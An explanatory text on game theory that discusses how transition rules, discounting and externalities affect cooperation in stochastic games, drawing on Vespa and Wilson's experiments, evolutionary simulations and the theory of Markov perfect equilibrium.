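In a single prisoner's dilemma, cooperation suggests that a player cares about something other than their own payoff. In Low, a player who cares only about their own payoff will cooperate if they are patient enough and expect their partner to cooperate too. Similarly, *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* notes that evolution can favour cooperation in a stochastic game even if it would disfavour cooperation in every state taken alone.

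So cooperation in Low is poor evidence of kindness. It is better evidence of foresight, but a kind player with no foresight would cooperate too. For someone who values the partner's payoff as highly as their own and ignores the future, cooperating gives a higher combined payoff than defecting, whether the partner cooperates (200 versus 155) or defects (155 versus 120).

Splitting the effect of a choice on the other player into two parts helps separate kindness from foresight. Vespa and Wilson call the effect on the other's current payoff a static externality, and the effect on the other's future payoffs through the state a dynamic externality. If a player in Low defects on a cooperator, the partner's payoff for the round drops from 100 to 30, a static loss of 70. The game also stays in Low, so if both players then return to the Markov equilibrium, the partner loses another 38.6 in discounted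 future payoffs. The defector loses the same 38.6, which is more than the 25 gained by defecting.

A fixed table can contain only static externalities. Vespa and Wilson also designed the reverse case, a pair of tables in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action:

| Own action | Payoff in Low | Payoff in High |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 100 | 130 |
| Defect | 125 | 190 |

The transition rule is the same as before. The average values of 138.6 and 151.4, the payoffs from each deviation and the threshold of 5/13 are also unchanged, because calculating them did not involve the static externality.

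This version is a better test of foresight. A kind but short-sighted player would now defect in Low, because cooperating costs the player 25 and doesn't help the partner in that round. Players who want more money for themselves, their partner or both have a reason to cooperate only if they look ahead.

Defection in Low is harder to interpret because it may come from distrust. The game moves to High only if both players cooperate, so a player who cooperates alone gets 30 instead of 60 in the original tables and stays in Low. Suppose the player believes the partner will cooperate this round with probability p and expects both to follow the Markov equilibrium afterwards. Cooperating gains 38.6 − 25 = 13.6 if the partner cooperates and loses 30 if not, so it is worthwhile only if p is at least 30/43.6, or about 69%. Even a patient player should therefore defect if they are only 60% sure that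 the partner will cooperate. A researcher can rule out distrust by using a programmed partner and telling the player what it will do.

### What cooperation in High is evidence of

With the original tables, such a partner can also make High a test of kindness. If the program always cooperates in Low and defects in High, a selfish player does best by defecting in High, whatever their discount factor. A player who gives the partner's payoff equal weight will cooperate, because their combined payoff is then 410 instead of 380.

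For intermediate degrees of kindness, patience matters again, so two equally kind players can behave differently in High if one is more patient. Suppose a player values each cent the partner gets at w cents of their own. A player who ignores the future values cooperating in High at 130 + 280w and defecting at 190 + 190w, so they cooperate once w reaches two thirds. A player with a discount factor of 0.75 also counts the benefit to both players of staying in High, so cooperating a single time is better for them than following the Markov equilibrium if w exceeds one sixth.

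The partner's strategy matters just as much. Against someone who defects in both states, a selfish player who defects in High gets 190 once and then 60 for ever, a discounted average of 92.5. By cooperating in every round, the same player can single-handedly keep the game in High and get 130 each time, which is better for anyone with a discount factor above 6/13, or about 0.46. In High, a patient player therefore makes the most money by cooperating with a constant defector, behaviour that would look naive or exceptionally generous in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

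Defecting on a cooperator in High isn't necessarily selfish either. The two players receive 400 in total if both cooperate and 410 if only one does, and the game stays in High either way. A player who weighs both payoffs equally would therefore defect if sure that the partner was about to cooperate. A selfish player would do the same, so we can't tell the two apart in that situation.

### Sustaining cooperation in High

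Both players would earn more by cooperating in both states than they do in the Markov equilibrium. Each would get 100 once and 200 from then on, an average of 175 instead of 138.6. But if both cooperated unconditionally, either could defect in High and get 280 instead of 200. This would not reduce the defector's later payoffs, because the state would not change and the partner would not react.

Players therefore need a threat. Grim trigger, the threat to defect permanently after a defection, is credible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but not here. As the constant defector showed, a patient player in High gains by cooperating even when the other defects, so patient, selfish players would not carry out the threat.

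A credible alternative is to cooperate in both states until somebody defects, then switch to the Markov equilibrium. After a defection in High, the game is still in High, so the defector gets 280 followed by a stream with an average value of 151.4. With δ at 0.75, this is worth 0.25 × 280 + 0.75 × 151.4, or about 183.6, which is less than the 200 from continuing to cooperate.

For other discount factors, the condition is

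200 ≥ (1 − δ) × 280 + δ(190 + 100δ)/(1 + δ),

which simplifies to 18δ² + δ − 8 ≥ 0 and holds from about 0.639. Vespa and Wilson put the threshold at 0.623. One gets almost exactly that number by fixing the value of the punishment at 151.4, its level for a discount factor of 0.75, but this value changes with δ. The difference doesn't affect their experiment, since 0.75 is above both.

They also describe a harsher punishment, in which a player who defects in High has to cooperate from then on while the other defects. The punished player then gets 130 per round, and the threshold falls to 80/150, or about 0.533. No punishment in High can be harsher, because a player can always guarantee 130 there by cooperating.

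Once in High, the pair can earn the most by taking turns. One cooperates while the other defects, and they swap roles each round. Together they earn 410 per round, more than from permanent joint cooperation, because the High table violates the extra condition 2R > T + S. Counting from the first round, which is in Low, the player who cooperates first in High averages 170.7 and the other 186.8. Vespa and Wilson (2015), in *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection*, an earlier version of the study, add that equilibria exist in which each player gets arbitrarily close to 178.75, half of the joint maximum.

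The threat of returning to Low helps sustain this arrangement. A player who defects when it is their turn to cooperate gets 190 instead of 130, but the game then drops to Low because both players have defected. If the players then revert to the Markov equilibrium, defecting is worth 151.4 on average, compared with 194.3 for cooperating on that turn. Players who take turns cooperate in only half of their choices in High, but they earn more than a pair that always cooperates.

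### Changing only the transition rule

Keeping both payoff tables and replacing the transition rule shows how much of the incentive comes from that rule. Vespa and Wilson tried three replacements. In the first, the game stays in High only if both players cooperate. In the second, the state changes by chance, moving from Low to High with 60% probability and back with 20%. They chose these probabilities to roughly match how often the state had been High in sessions of the original game. In the third, each run stays in one state throughout.

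The next table shows the total a defector loses in later rounds, discounted at δ = 0.75. In the middle column, the partner always cooperates in Low and defects in High. In the last column, the partner cooperates until the defection, then switches to the best symmetric Markov equilibrium. Under the last two rules, that equilibrium is joint defection in both states.

| Transition rule | Later loss from defecting in Low (gain now: 25) | Later loss from defecting in High (gain now: 80) |
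|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.6 | 145.7 |
| High requires joint cooperation | 38.6 | 184.3 |
| Chance moves the state | 0 | 51.2 |
| State never changes | 0 | 30.0 |

With either endogenous rule, the later loss exceeds the gain in both columns. When chance moves the state, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in Low with a partner who doesn't react. A trigger strategy can still support cooperation in Low, but not in High, where even permanent punishment cannot deter defection. As expected, people cooperated much less when chance moved the state.

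Vespa and Wilson's 2019 tables show the same contrast in the benefits of cooperation. Two players who always cooperate earn 38.7% more than two who always defect if chance picks the state, and 166.7% more if the players' own choices determine it.

Making High more fragile also changes what individual actions accomplish. Under the stricter rule, a player who cooperates alone in High gets 130 instead of 190 and the game drops to Low anyway, so a selfish player no longer has a reason to cooperate with a constant defector. Taking turns no longer works either. But permanent joint defection becomes an equilibrium, which makes grim trigger a credible threat.

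Under the stricter rule, even unconditional cooperation can be worthwhile for selfish players if they value future payoffs enough. If both players otherwise always cooperate, a player who defects once in High gains 80 but moves the next round to Low, where each player gets 100 instead of 200. With a discount factor of δ, that loss is worth 100δ, so the player no longer benefits from defecting once δ reaches 0.8. In the experiment, δ was 0.75, which makes the loss 75 and leaves defection slightly better.

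Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive a general condition of this kind. In their game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a benefit, which is b in a productive state and a smaller amount, b′, in a degraded one. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and joint cooperation restores the productive one. Defecting once on an unconditional cooperator saves c now and loses b − b′ in the next round, so unconditional cooperation is stable if

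δ > c/(b − b′).

With a cost of 1 and benefits of 5 and 2, the threshold discount factor is one third. If the benefit were the same in both states, no discount factor would be high enough, so repetition alone cannot support unconditional cooperation. Geng and colleagues also simulated programs that learned by trial and error with these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.999. The programs started out defecting and learned to cooperate in both states.

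The same game has another equilibrium, in which players cooperate in the productive state and defect in the degraded one. After a single defection, both defect forever. This looks like grim trigger, and Geng and colleagues argue that the two correspond formally, but neither player has to remember the defection because the degraded state records it. An observer who saw only the actions might conclude that the players were punishing the earlier defection, when they were responding to the current state.

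### Recovery and group size

A transition rule also determines how long damage lasts. In a game from *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), any defection in a prosperous state leads to a degraded state where both players get nothing. The environment then recovers with probability q each round, whatever the players do.

With the usual payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 3 for joint cooperation, a defection gains 2 and then loses 3 in every round until recovery. If the partner always cooperates in the prosperous state, a selfish player does better to cooperate once δ reaches 2/(5 − 2q). That threshold is about 0.67 if recovery takes one round (q = 1), 0.5 if the chance of recovery is one half (q = 0.5), and 0.4 if the damage is permanent (q = 0). Slow recovery therefore makes it easier for selfish players to sustain cooperation,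 but it also means that any mistake lowers payoffs for longer. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because, if the partner is going to defect, the state will degrade anyway and the best response is to defect too.

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* examines this relation between recovery times and patience in a model of collective action on climate change, along with the severity of a collapse and the number of actors. Geng and colleagues give a formula for the effect of group size in a public goods game, in which k players decide whether to contribute and share the multiplied contributions equally. The multiplier is r in the prosperous state and r′ in the degraded one. The chance of degradation equals the share of players who defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Unconditional cooperation is then stable only if

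k < r + δ(r − r′).

With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and a discount factor near 1, the right-hand side is about 4.4, so the limit is four players. In a larger group, each player gains more by defecting and has less influence on whether the state degrades.

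## Do players respond to the transition rule?

If players take the future into account, they should cooperate more when their own choices determine the next state than when chance does, even if each state's payoffs are the same in both cases. Vespa and Wilson tested this in a 2019 experiment with 252 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Vespa and Wilson kept the Low table of their 2017 game and wrote two new tables for High, which they call easy and difficult. Payoffs are in US cents, with the cooperator's payoff first where the choices differ:

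| Choices | Low | High (easy) | High (difficult) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100 each | 180 each | 180 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | 30, 125 | 75, 250 | 25, 300 |
| Both defect | 60 each | 150 each | 150 each |

In High, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is 70 cents in the easy version and 120 in the difficult one. A cooperator also loses more against a defector in the difficult version, so both greed and fear increase. When only one player defects, the combined payoff is 325 in both versions, so someone who cared only about the total would have no reason to play differently.

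Vespa and Wilson combined each version with three transition rules:

- **Endogenous:** play starts in Low, moves to High if both players cooperate, and returns to Low if both defect.
- **Exogenous:** play starts in Low, and from the second round onwards each state is equally likely, whatever the players do.
- **Static:** chance picks Low or High at the start of a run, and the state stays the same until the run ends.

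Each participant played 15 runs under one of the six combinations, with changing, anonymous partners. After each round, a run had a 75% chance of continuing. The researchers used the same randomly drawn run lengths for every combination, so chance variation in run length can't explain differences between combinations.

### What theory predicts

Joint defection in both states is the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium in all six games. Permanent defection is therefore a credible threat, and it is also the harshest one available. Suppose both players use grim trigger and the game is in High. The table compares the gain from defecting with the total loss in later rounds, discounted at 0.75:

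| Transition rule | Later loss | More than the easy gain (70)? | More than the difficult gain (120)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 90 | Yes | No |
| Exogenous | 105 | Yes | No |
| Endogenous | 292.5 | Yes | Yes |

Under the static rule, a defector gets 150 instead of 180 in each later round, which adds up to a loss of 90 over the three later rounds played on average. If chance picks the state, the loss per round is 30 in High and 40 in Low, which averages 35 and adds up to 105. Under the endogenous rule, the players get 150 once and then drop to Low, where they get 60 per round instead of 180.

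Selfish players can therefore sustain cooperation in High under all three rules in the easy version, but only under the endogenous rule in the difficult version. Cooperation in Low alone is possible in every game.

### What people did

The cooperation rates below cover the first five rounds of each of the last five runs, when participants had plenty of experience:

| Transition rule | Easy | Difficult | Change (percentage points) |
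|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 60% | 35% | −25 |
| Exogenous | 56% | 38% | −18 |
| Endogenous | 63% | 61% | −2 |

This is the predicted pattern. The drops under the static and exogenous rules are statistically significant, while the two-point drop under the endogenous rule is not.

Theory was less accurate in predicting how much people would cooperate. In the easy version, joint cooperation pays far more under the endogenous rule than under the other two, yet cooperation rates hardly differed. In the difficult version, people cooperated in 21% of High rounds under the static rule and 26% under the exogenous rule, although no equilibrium allows it. Cooperation seems to have depended more on whether it could be an equilibrium than on how much it paid.

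People responded to the endogenous rule before they had any experience of it. In the first round of the first run, 76% cooperated in each endogenous version, compared with 38% to 64% in Low in the other four games. One possible reason is that cooperating under the endogenous rule requires little trust. Someone choosing between grim trigger and permanent defection in the first round does better with grim trigger if they think their partner is at least 8% likely to use it too. In the static Low game, the threshold is 24%.

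### Correcting for the states players reach

Comparing transition rules by cooperation within each state can be seriously misleading, because under an endogenous rule the players' choices determine which states they spend time in.

Cooperation rates can differ between states even when no player's choice depends on the state. Suppose ten pairs play five rounds under the endogenous rule, and eight pairs always cooperate while two always defect. All ten start in Low, but the cooperative pairs move to High after one round and the others stay. Pairs spend 18 rounds in Low and cooperate in 8 of them, so the cooperation rate is 44% in Low and 100% in High. Under a static rule, the same people would have cooperated about 80% of the time in both states.

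Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Supplement to "Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games"*, report that in first rounds in Low in the easy version of the experiment, people cooperated 82% of the time under the endogenous rule and 74% under the static rule. These rounds include every pair, before any selection has taken place. Across all Low rounds, cooperation was lower under the endogenous rule (48%) than under the static rule (64%), but selection affects this comparison, so it doesn't show that the endogenous rule discouraged cooperation in Low.

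To compare overall rates fairly, Vespa and Wilson adjusted the static and exogenous data to have the same mix of states as the endogenous data:

1. For each round t from 1 to 5, they calculated λₜ, the share of endogenous games that were in High.
2. For the same round under the other rule, they calculated the cooperation rates in Low and High, cₜ(Low) and cₜ(High).
3. They weighted these rates by 1 − λₜ and λₜ, then averaged over the five rounds:

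adjusted rate = ⅕ Σₜ [(1 − λₜ) cₜ(Low) + λₜ cₜ(High)].

The adjusted rates for the easy and difficult versions are 60% and 32% under the static rule and 55% and 36% under the exogenous rule, so the mix of states doesn't explain the results.

The adjustment works in only one direction. When chance picks the state, cooperative and uncooperative pairs are equally likely to be in High, so the rate measured there applies to pairs in general. Under the endogenous rule, most pairs in High have managed to cooperate, and no weighting can show how the other pairs would have behaved there.

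### Spill-over between states

Under the static rule, a run in Low is the same game in the easy and difficult versions, because only the High payoffs differ. But by the last five runs, both players cooperated in the first round of 55% of Low games in the easy version and 32% in the difficult version.

This difference was learned. In the first run, people in the difficult version cooperated slightly more in Low, though not significantly. The number of a participant's first ten runs that were in High was random, so Vespa and Wilson could measure the effect of that experience. An increase of one standard deviation (about 1.6 runs) lowered later first-round cooperation in Low by ten percentage points.

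Under the exogenous rule, cooperation could also break down within a run. Of the pairs who both cooperated in the first round and were in Low in the fifth, 79% both cooperated in that round in the easy version, compared with 43% in the difficult version. For pairs who stayed in Low throughout under the static rule, the figures were 93% and 79%. Cooperating in Low and tolerating defection in High would have been an equilibrium, but many pairs who defected in High kept defecting after they returned to Low.

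Vespa and Wilson suggest that in games with many states, cooperation may depend on whether players can sustain it in the worst state. Spill-over between games in the same test session means that a person's score in one game can depend on the others, even if that game's payoffs and rules haven't changed.

### Which strategies did people use?

The endogenous rule allows a direct test of whether people use Markov strategies. If a player cooperates in the first two rounds and their partner cooperates in the first, the third round is in High whatever the partner does in the second, because only joint defection leads back to Low. A player using a Markov strategy would therefore ignore the partner's second-round choice.

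Most people didn't respond to the transition rule. In the easy version, 96% cooperated in the third round if their partner had just cooperated, and 24% if their partner had just defected. In the difficult version, the figures were 97% and 17%.

To find out which strategies people were using in their 2017 game, Vespa and Wilson used strategy frequency estimation, a method from research on repeated games. It works as follows:

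1. Choose a list of candidate strategies. Vespa and Wilson used ten, including the four Markov strategies, tit-for-tat and several trigger strategies.
2. For each sequence of choices, work out what each strategy would have done in each round, given what the partner actually did.
3. Assume that people follow their strategy in each round with probability β and otherwise make a mistake. If a strategy matches k out of n choices, the probability that it would produce the sequence is βᵏ(1 − β)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.
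4. Average these probabilities over the strategies, weighted by the share of people assumed to use each one.
5. Find the shares and the value of β that make the whole set of data most likely.

For example, suppose both players cooperate in Low, and the next three rounds are all in High. In those three rounds, the player cooperates, defects and cooperates, while the partner defects, cooperates and cooperates. Tit-for-tat matches all four of the player's choices, unconditional cooperation matches three, and the Markov equilibrium, which cooperates only in Low, matches two. With β at 0.826, the value estimated for this game, the probabilities of the player's four choices under these strategies are 0.47, 0.10 and 0.02, respectively. The sequence is therefore mainly evidence for tit-for-tat, but it doesn't rule out the other two.

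The estimated mix for the last five runs was:

| Strategy | Share |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 25% |
| Cooperate in Low, defect in High (the Markov equilibrium) | 21% |
| Cooperate until a defection, then play the Markov equilibrium | 21% |
| Always cooperate | 12% |
| Cooperate until a defection, then always defect | 11% |
| Take turns defecting in High | 6% |
| Always defect | 2% |
| Tit-for-tat, but defect first | 2% |

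About a fifth of the play looks like the Markov equilibrium, and 68% comes from strategies that would keep cooperating in both states if paired with each other.

The exact shares are less certain than they look in the table. The standard error of the Markov equilibrium's share is 13 percentage points, and only half of the sequences match any candidate strategy perfectly. Strategies that differ only after a defection also can't be told apart in pairs that never defect. When Vespa and Wilson added a strategy that takes turns in High but starts by cooperating, it received a share of 23%, and the share of the trigger strategy that reverts to the Markov equilibrium fell from 21% to zero. The Markov equilibrium's share barely changed. The estimates are therefore better evidence that most people reacted to past choices than of exactly how they reacted.

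### Removing one externality at a time

Vespa and Wilson also ran versions of the 2017 game without its dynamic externality, without its static externality, and with the stricter transition rule for staying in High.

| Version | Cooperate in Low, defect in High | Always defect | Strategies that sustain joint cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 21% | 2% | 68% |
| High requires joint cooperation | 4% | 2% | 91% |
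| No dynamic externality (chance moves the state) | 7% | 58% | 26% |
| No static externality, 190 for defecting in High | 28% | 8% | 32% |
| No static externality, 280 for defecting in High | 65% | 5% | 25% |

The first three versions have identical payoff tables, so differences in cooperation between them come from the transition rule. When chance moved the state, cooperation in High was just under 10% by the last five runs, compared with a little over 50% in the original game. It was just above 20% when runs stayed in High throughout. Cooperation in Low was also higher when runs stayed there than when chance could move them to High, which again looks like spill-over.

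Removing the static externality made people more likely to play the Markov equilibrium, especially when defecting in High paid 280. But without the externality, each player gets 130 from joint cooperation in High and at least 190 from joint defection, so a pair can beat the Markov equilibrium only by taking turns. Vespa and Wilson acknowledge that people may have played the equilibrium because taking turns was hard to arrange, rather than because their choices no longer affected their partner's current payoff.

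Vespa and Wilson also propose an index for predicting when people will play the Markov equilibrium. It measures how confident a player must be that the partner will use a cooperative trigger strategy before it is worth using one too. The index is about 25% in the original game, and 100% when a trigger strategy can't support any symmetric equilibrium better than the Markov one. Cooperation beyond the Markov equilibrium was generally lower in versions of the game with a higher index. Vespa and Wilson developed the index after seeing these results, so it still needs testing on new games.

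### Experiments with many states

Markov strategies have fitted behaviour better in experiments with larger state spaces. In *The dynamic free rider problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2013), groups of three or five people built up a public good that never wore out. In each round, players divided their income between private spending and the public good, whose accumulated stock was the state. A stock of g gave every player 2√g per round.

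*The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* compares a game in which players can turn part of a shared stock back into private spending with one in which investments are permanent. The Markov equilibrium predicts a larger stock when investments are permanent. In this equilibrium, people invest less as the stock grows, so one person's contribution reduces what others put in later. If withdrawals are possible, the others can even undo the contribution. The most efficient subgame-perfect equilibrium predicts the opposite, a larger stock when investments are reversible. The abstract of the published version reports that stocks were larger when investments were permanent, as the Markov equilibrium predicts.

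Battaglini and colleagues also compared the full game with a one-round version, in which they paid players for the stock according to its continuation value in the Markov equilibrium. Anyone using Markov strategies therefore had the same incentives to invest in both versions, but the one-round version had no later rounds in which to punish or reward others. People invested about as much in both, which suggests that punishments and rewards had little effect in the full game. Groups did invest more than the equilibrium level at the start, and they later withdrew the excess if they could.

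Vespa (2020) studied a shared resource in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*. The most common behaviour fitted equilibrium Markov strategies, even when cooperation would have paid well, although these strategies became less common as the incentives to cooperate grew. The most efficient equilibrium was symmetric, so the need to take turns wasn't what prevented cooperation. In *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, Salz and Vespa (2020) had people play firms that enter and leave a market. Vespa and Wilson list this among the experiments that equilibrium Markov strategies describe well.

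The number of states probably doesn't explain why people condition on history more in the two-state game than in these games. Vespa and Wilson added small random changes to the payoffs of their 2017 game, which raised the number of states from 2 to 22 and the number of Markov strategies from 4 to about 4.2 million. The estimated share of the Markov equilibrium fell from 21% to 14%. But the extra states came from chance alone, and Vespa and Wilson did not test a larger set of states that depends on the players' choices.

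The number of actions may also affect cooperation. Battaglini and colleagues cite an earlier version of Vespa's study in which people could cooperate when they had two actions but not when they had three. A defection is obvious when there are only two actions, but with many, a player may struggle to tell whether a partner who took slightly more than expected was cheating, and to decide how severely to respond.

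Vespa and Wilson examined individual choices, while Battaglini and colleagues mainly compared the group's total stock. Different strategies can produce the same total. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game* (2014), pairs of people extracted a resource in continuous time and settled at several different stock levels. Simple rules of thumb led to levels similar to those of the best equilibrium, so an outcome close to an equilibrium doesn't show that people worked out the equilibrium.

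Factors other than the payoffs and the transition rule may also affect how players behave. Bonfrisco, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *Averting Depletion in a Two-Player Common Pool Resource Game*, link cooperation to being seen, expecting to meet again and biophilia (an affinity for living things).

### Evolving populations

A transition rule can affect cooperation even if nobody thinks ahead. Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players, each with a fixed strategy that depended on the current state and what happened in the previous round. The players all played each other in a two-state game. A randomly chosen player then compared its payoff with another's and was more likely to copy the other's strategy if that player had earned more. Occasionally, a player adopted a random new strategy instead.

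In both states, a player who cooperates gives up c = 1. The partner gains b₁ = 2 in the rich state and b₂ = 1.2 in the poor one. The next round is in the rich state only if both players cooperate. Populations quickly evolved towards full cooperation in this game, but not when the state was always rich or always poor.

The explanation involves a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players chose the same action in the previous round and defects otherwise. Suppose both players use it and have been cooperating. If one defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. We can compare three rounds of play, without discounting:

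- Cooperating throughout gives 3(b₁ − c), or 3.
- Defecting once gives b₁, then 0 from joint defection, and then b₂ − c, because joint defection has led to the poor state. The total is 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2.

Cooperation is therefore stable if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. If every round were in the rich state, the third payoff after a defection would be 1, and defecting and cooperating would give equal totals. If every round were in the poor state, defecting would give a total of 1.4 and cooperating 0.6.

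Hilbe and colleagues derive a general condition for rules under which the next state depends only on the players' choices. Let q₂ be the probability that the next round is in the rich state after joint cooperation, and q₀ the probability after joint defection. Win-stay, lose-shift is then an equilibrium if

(2q₂ − q₀)b₁ + (1 − 2q₂ + q₀)b₂ ≥ 2c.

The state that follows a unilateral defection doesn't matter, because both players defect in the next round and get nothing in either state. With the payoffs above, the left-hand side has to be at least 2:

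| Joint cooperation leads to | Joint defection leads to | Left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| Rich state | Poor state | 2.8 |
| Rich state | Rich state | 2.0 |
| Poor state | Poor state | 1.2 |
| Poor state | Rich state | 0.4 |

A changing state makes cooperation harder to sustain if joint defection leads to a better game. Without chance, there are eight possible rules for whether joint cooperation, unilateral defection and joint defection each lead to the rich or the poor state. Under six of them, the simulated players spent more time in the rich state than in the poor one, but they cooperated under only two, where joint cooperation leads to the rich state and joint defection to the poor one. Time spent in the rich state is therefore a poor measure of cooperation.

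Cooperation also depends on how quickly defection reduces its benefits. In a public goods game with four players and five states, Hilbe and colleagues found a cooperation rate of 90% when any defection immediately reduced the benefits of cooperation to their lowest level. The rate was 77% when the benefits fell gradually with the number of defectors, 68% when the reduction was delayed, and 15% when the benefits stayed at their highest level whatever the players did.

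These populations learned by imitation, so their response to the transition rule does not by itself prove foresight. The same caution applies to people who have played many runs. The high cooperation rate in the first round of Vespa and Wilson's 2019 experiment is better evidence that people thought ahead, because they had only read the instructions by then.

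## Which equilibrium should observed play be compared with?

People in Vespa and Wilson's two-state game mostly reacted to what their partners had done, while people who shared a larger stock mostly reacted to the stock. Neither pattern is irrational in itself, because a stochastic game can have several kinds of equilibrium, and the same record of play can fit one kind but not another.

### Empty threats

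Suppose two selfish players in the original two-state game both use grim trigger, with a discount factor of 0.75. They cooperate in Low, move to High and cooperate there for ever. If one player defects in High, that player gets 280 once. The other player then always defects, and the first does best by cooperating, which gives 130 per round. Defecting is worth 0.25 × 280 + 0.75 × 130 = 167.5 on average, less than the 200 from continuing to cooperate. In the first round, defecting is worth about 76 and cooperating is worth 175. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so both playing grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium.

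But the threat is not credible, since a patient player in High would rather cooperate with a constant defector than carry it out. Nash equilibrium allows such threats because it compares strategies only by what they earn from the start of the game. If a threat works, the rounds in which it would be carried out are never reached, so a bad plan for those rounds doesn't lower the player's payoff.

Subgame perfection repairs this by making the same comparison after every history. Write vᵢ(s | h) for player i's expected payoff from history h onwards when everyone follows the strategies s. The strategies are subgame-perfect if

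vᵢ(s | h) ≥ vᵢ(ŝᵢ, s₋ᵢ | h)

for every player i, every history h and every alternative strategy ŝᵢ, where s₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. Grim trigger fails this test in High. The milder plan of returning to the Markov equilibrium after a defection passes it. For a single decision-maker, Garrido-Merchán points out, subgame perfection is the same requirement as Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from wherever it begins.

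Ordinary play gives little evidence about how players would act in states they don't reach. For example, a group that never overfishes never shows what it would do with a depleted stock. To find out, a researcher has to start some runs in the depleted state or ask the players for their plans.

### Which facts belong to the state?

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies, so its meaning depends on what counts as the state. In many models, the designer simply lists the states. Maskin and Tirole derive them from the game instead:

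1. Sort the possible histories at each date into groups, keeping histories apart if they leave players with different available actions.
2. Suppose that all players but one treat the histories within each group alike.
3. Check whether the remaining player would then rank their own continuation strategies in the same way after every history in a group. If this holds for every player, the sorting is consistent.
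4. Choose the consistent sorting with the broadest groups.

Maskin and Tirole prove that only one such sorting of histories exists if players who move at the same time can affect each other's decisions. Its groups are the payoff-relevant states, and a strategy is Markov if it prescribes the same play after every history in a group.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all histories fit into one group, because a player whose partner ignores the past has no reason to consider it either. The two-state game needs more than one group, because a patient player does better to defect in Low and cooperate in High, even against a partner who always defects.

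This procedure gives a precise way to separate the state of the game from a player's "punishing" state. The punishing state matters to each player only if the other also acts on it. Maskin and Tirole call this mutual dependence bootstrapping.

For many games, there is a quicker check. Two histories h and h′ belong together if they leave the same actions available and if, for each player i, there are a positive number α and a function β such that

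uᵢ(h′, f) = α uᵢ(h, f) + β(a₋ᵢ) for every possible future f.

Here, uᵢ is the player's payoff over the whole game and a₋ᵢ is what the others do in the current round. If payoffs add up across rounds, past winnings only add a constant, so they are not part of the state unless they affect what a player can do next, for example by forcing a bankrupt player to leave. Doubling all the stakes changes only α. A bonus of 10 whenever the partner cooperates this round makes no difference, because it doesn't change which of the player's own actions is better. A bonus that depends on the partner's later actions can matter, since the player may be able to influence those.

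The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected that Markov strategies can require strangely passive beliefs. If a bargainer's strategy is to demand half of the surplus, the other side must keep expecting a demand for half even after 17 rounds of demands for 60%. Maskin and Tirole replied that this example describes a game in which players are unsure of each other's preferences. Players in such a game learn about each other from what they observe, and the right concept is a version of Markov perfect equilibrium that takes their updated beliefs into account. A player who adjusts to a stubborn partner may therefore be learning about the partner rather than punishing them.

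The definition is also sensitive to tiny changes in payoffs. Suppose a defection permanently raised the temptation payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by a hundredth of a cent. Histories with and without a defection would then count as different states, and grim trigger would technically be a Markov strategy. To address this, Maskin and Tirole consider only equilibria close to the Markov perfect equilibria of the game without the tiny change, and they prove that such equilibria exist for almost all finite games.

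A careless list of states has a similar effect. If a researcher includes the last round's actions in the state, tit-for-tat counts as a Markov strategy even though the game is the same. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, recommend keeping the set of states as small as possible, though their reason is that this makes the conditions of their theorem more likely to hold.

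### Does a Markov equilibrium always exist?

Every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary strategies. Fink and Takahashi proved this in 1964, as *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) recounts. A stationary strategy is a Markov strategy that does not depend on the date, so in each state it gives each action a fixed probability.

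The proof looks for a combination of strategies that is a best reply to itself:

1. Fix a stationary strategy for every player, and call the combination x. Each player then faces a Markov decision process, because opponents with fixed habits act like part of the environment.
2. That problem has a best attainable value vᵢ(s) in each state s. It is the highest expected value of (1 − δ)uᵢ(a, s) + δvᵢ(s′) that the player can get by choosing an action, where s′ is the next state.
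3. Collect all the stationary strategies that use only actions attaining this maximum. There is at least one, and any mixture of two of them, state by state, is also in the collection.
4. Since δ is below 1, the distant future counts for little, so small changes in x cause only small changes in the values. Best replies therefore cannot stop being best replies in the limit.
5. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a combination x in which everyone's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

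No player can gain by deviating to a history-dependent strategy, because when the opponents play stationary strategies, some stationary reply is at least as good as any other. Each player's strategy is optimal from every state, so the equilibrium is Markov perfect.

The two-state game shows what the fixed point looks like. Take the values of the Markov equilibrium, 138.6 in Low and 151.4 in High, and add them to the current payoffs as in step 2. With a discount factor of 0.75, a player's payoffs become:

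| Own choice, partner's choice | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 138.6 | 163.6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 111.4 | 146.1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 135.2 | 183.6 |
| Defect, defect | 118.9 | 151.4 |

High is still a prisoner's dilemma, but Low has become a stag hunt. Joint cooperation is an equilibrium of the Low table, and joint defection is the equilibrium of the High table. They give 138.6 in Low and 151.4 in High, the same values used to calculate the tables. Joint defection is also an equilibrium of the Low table, but it would give players 118.9 instead of 138.6, so the table would have to be recalculated with new values.

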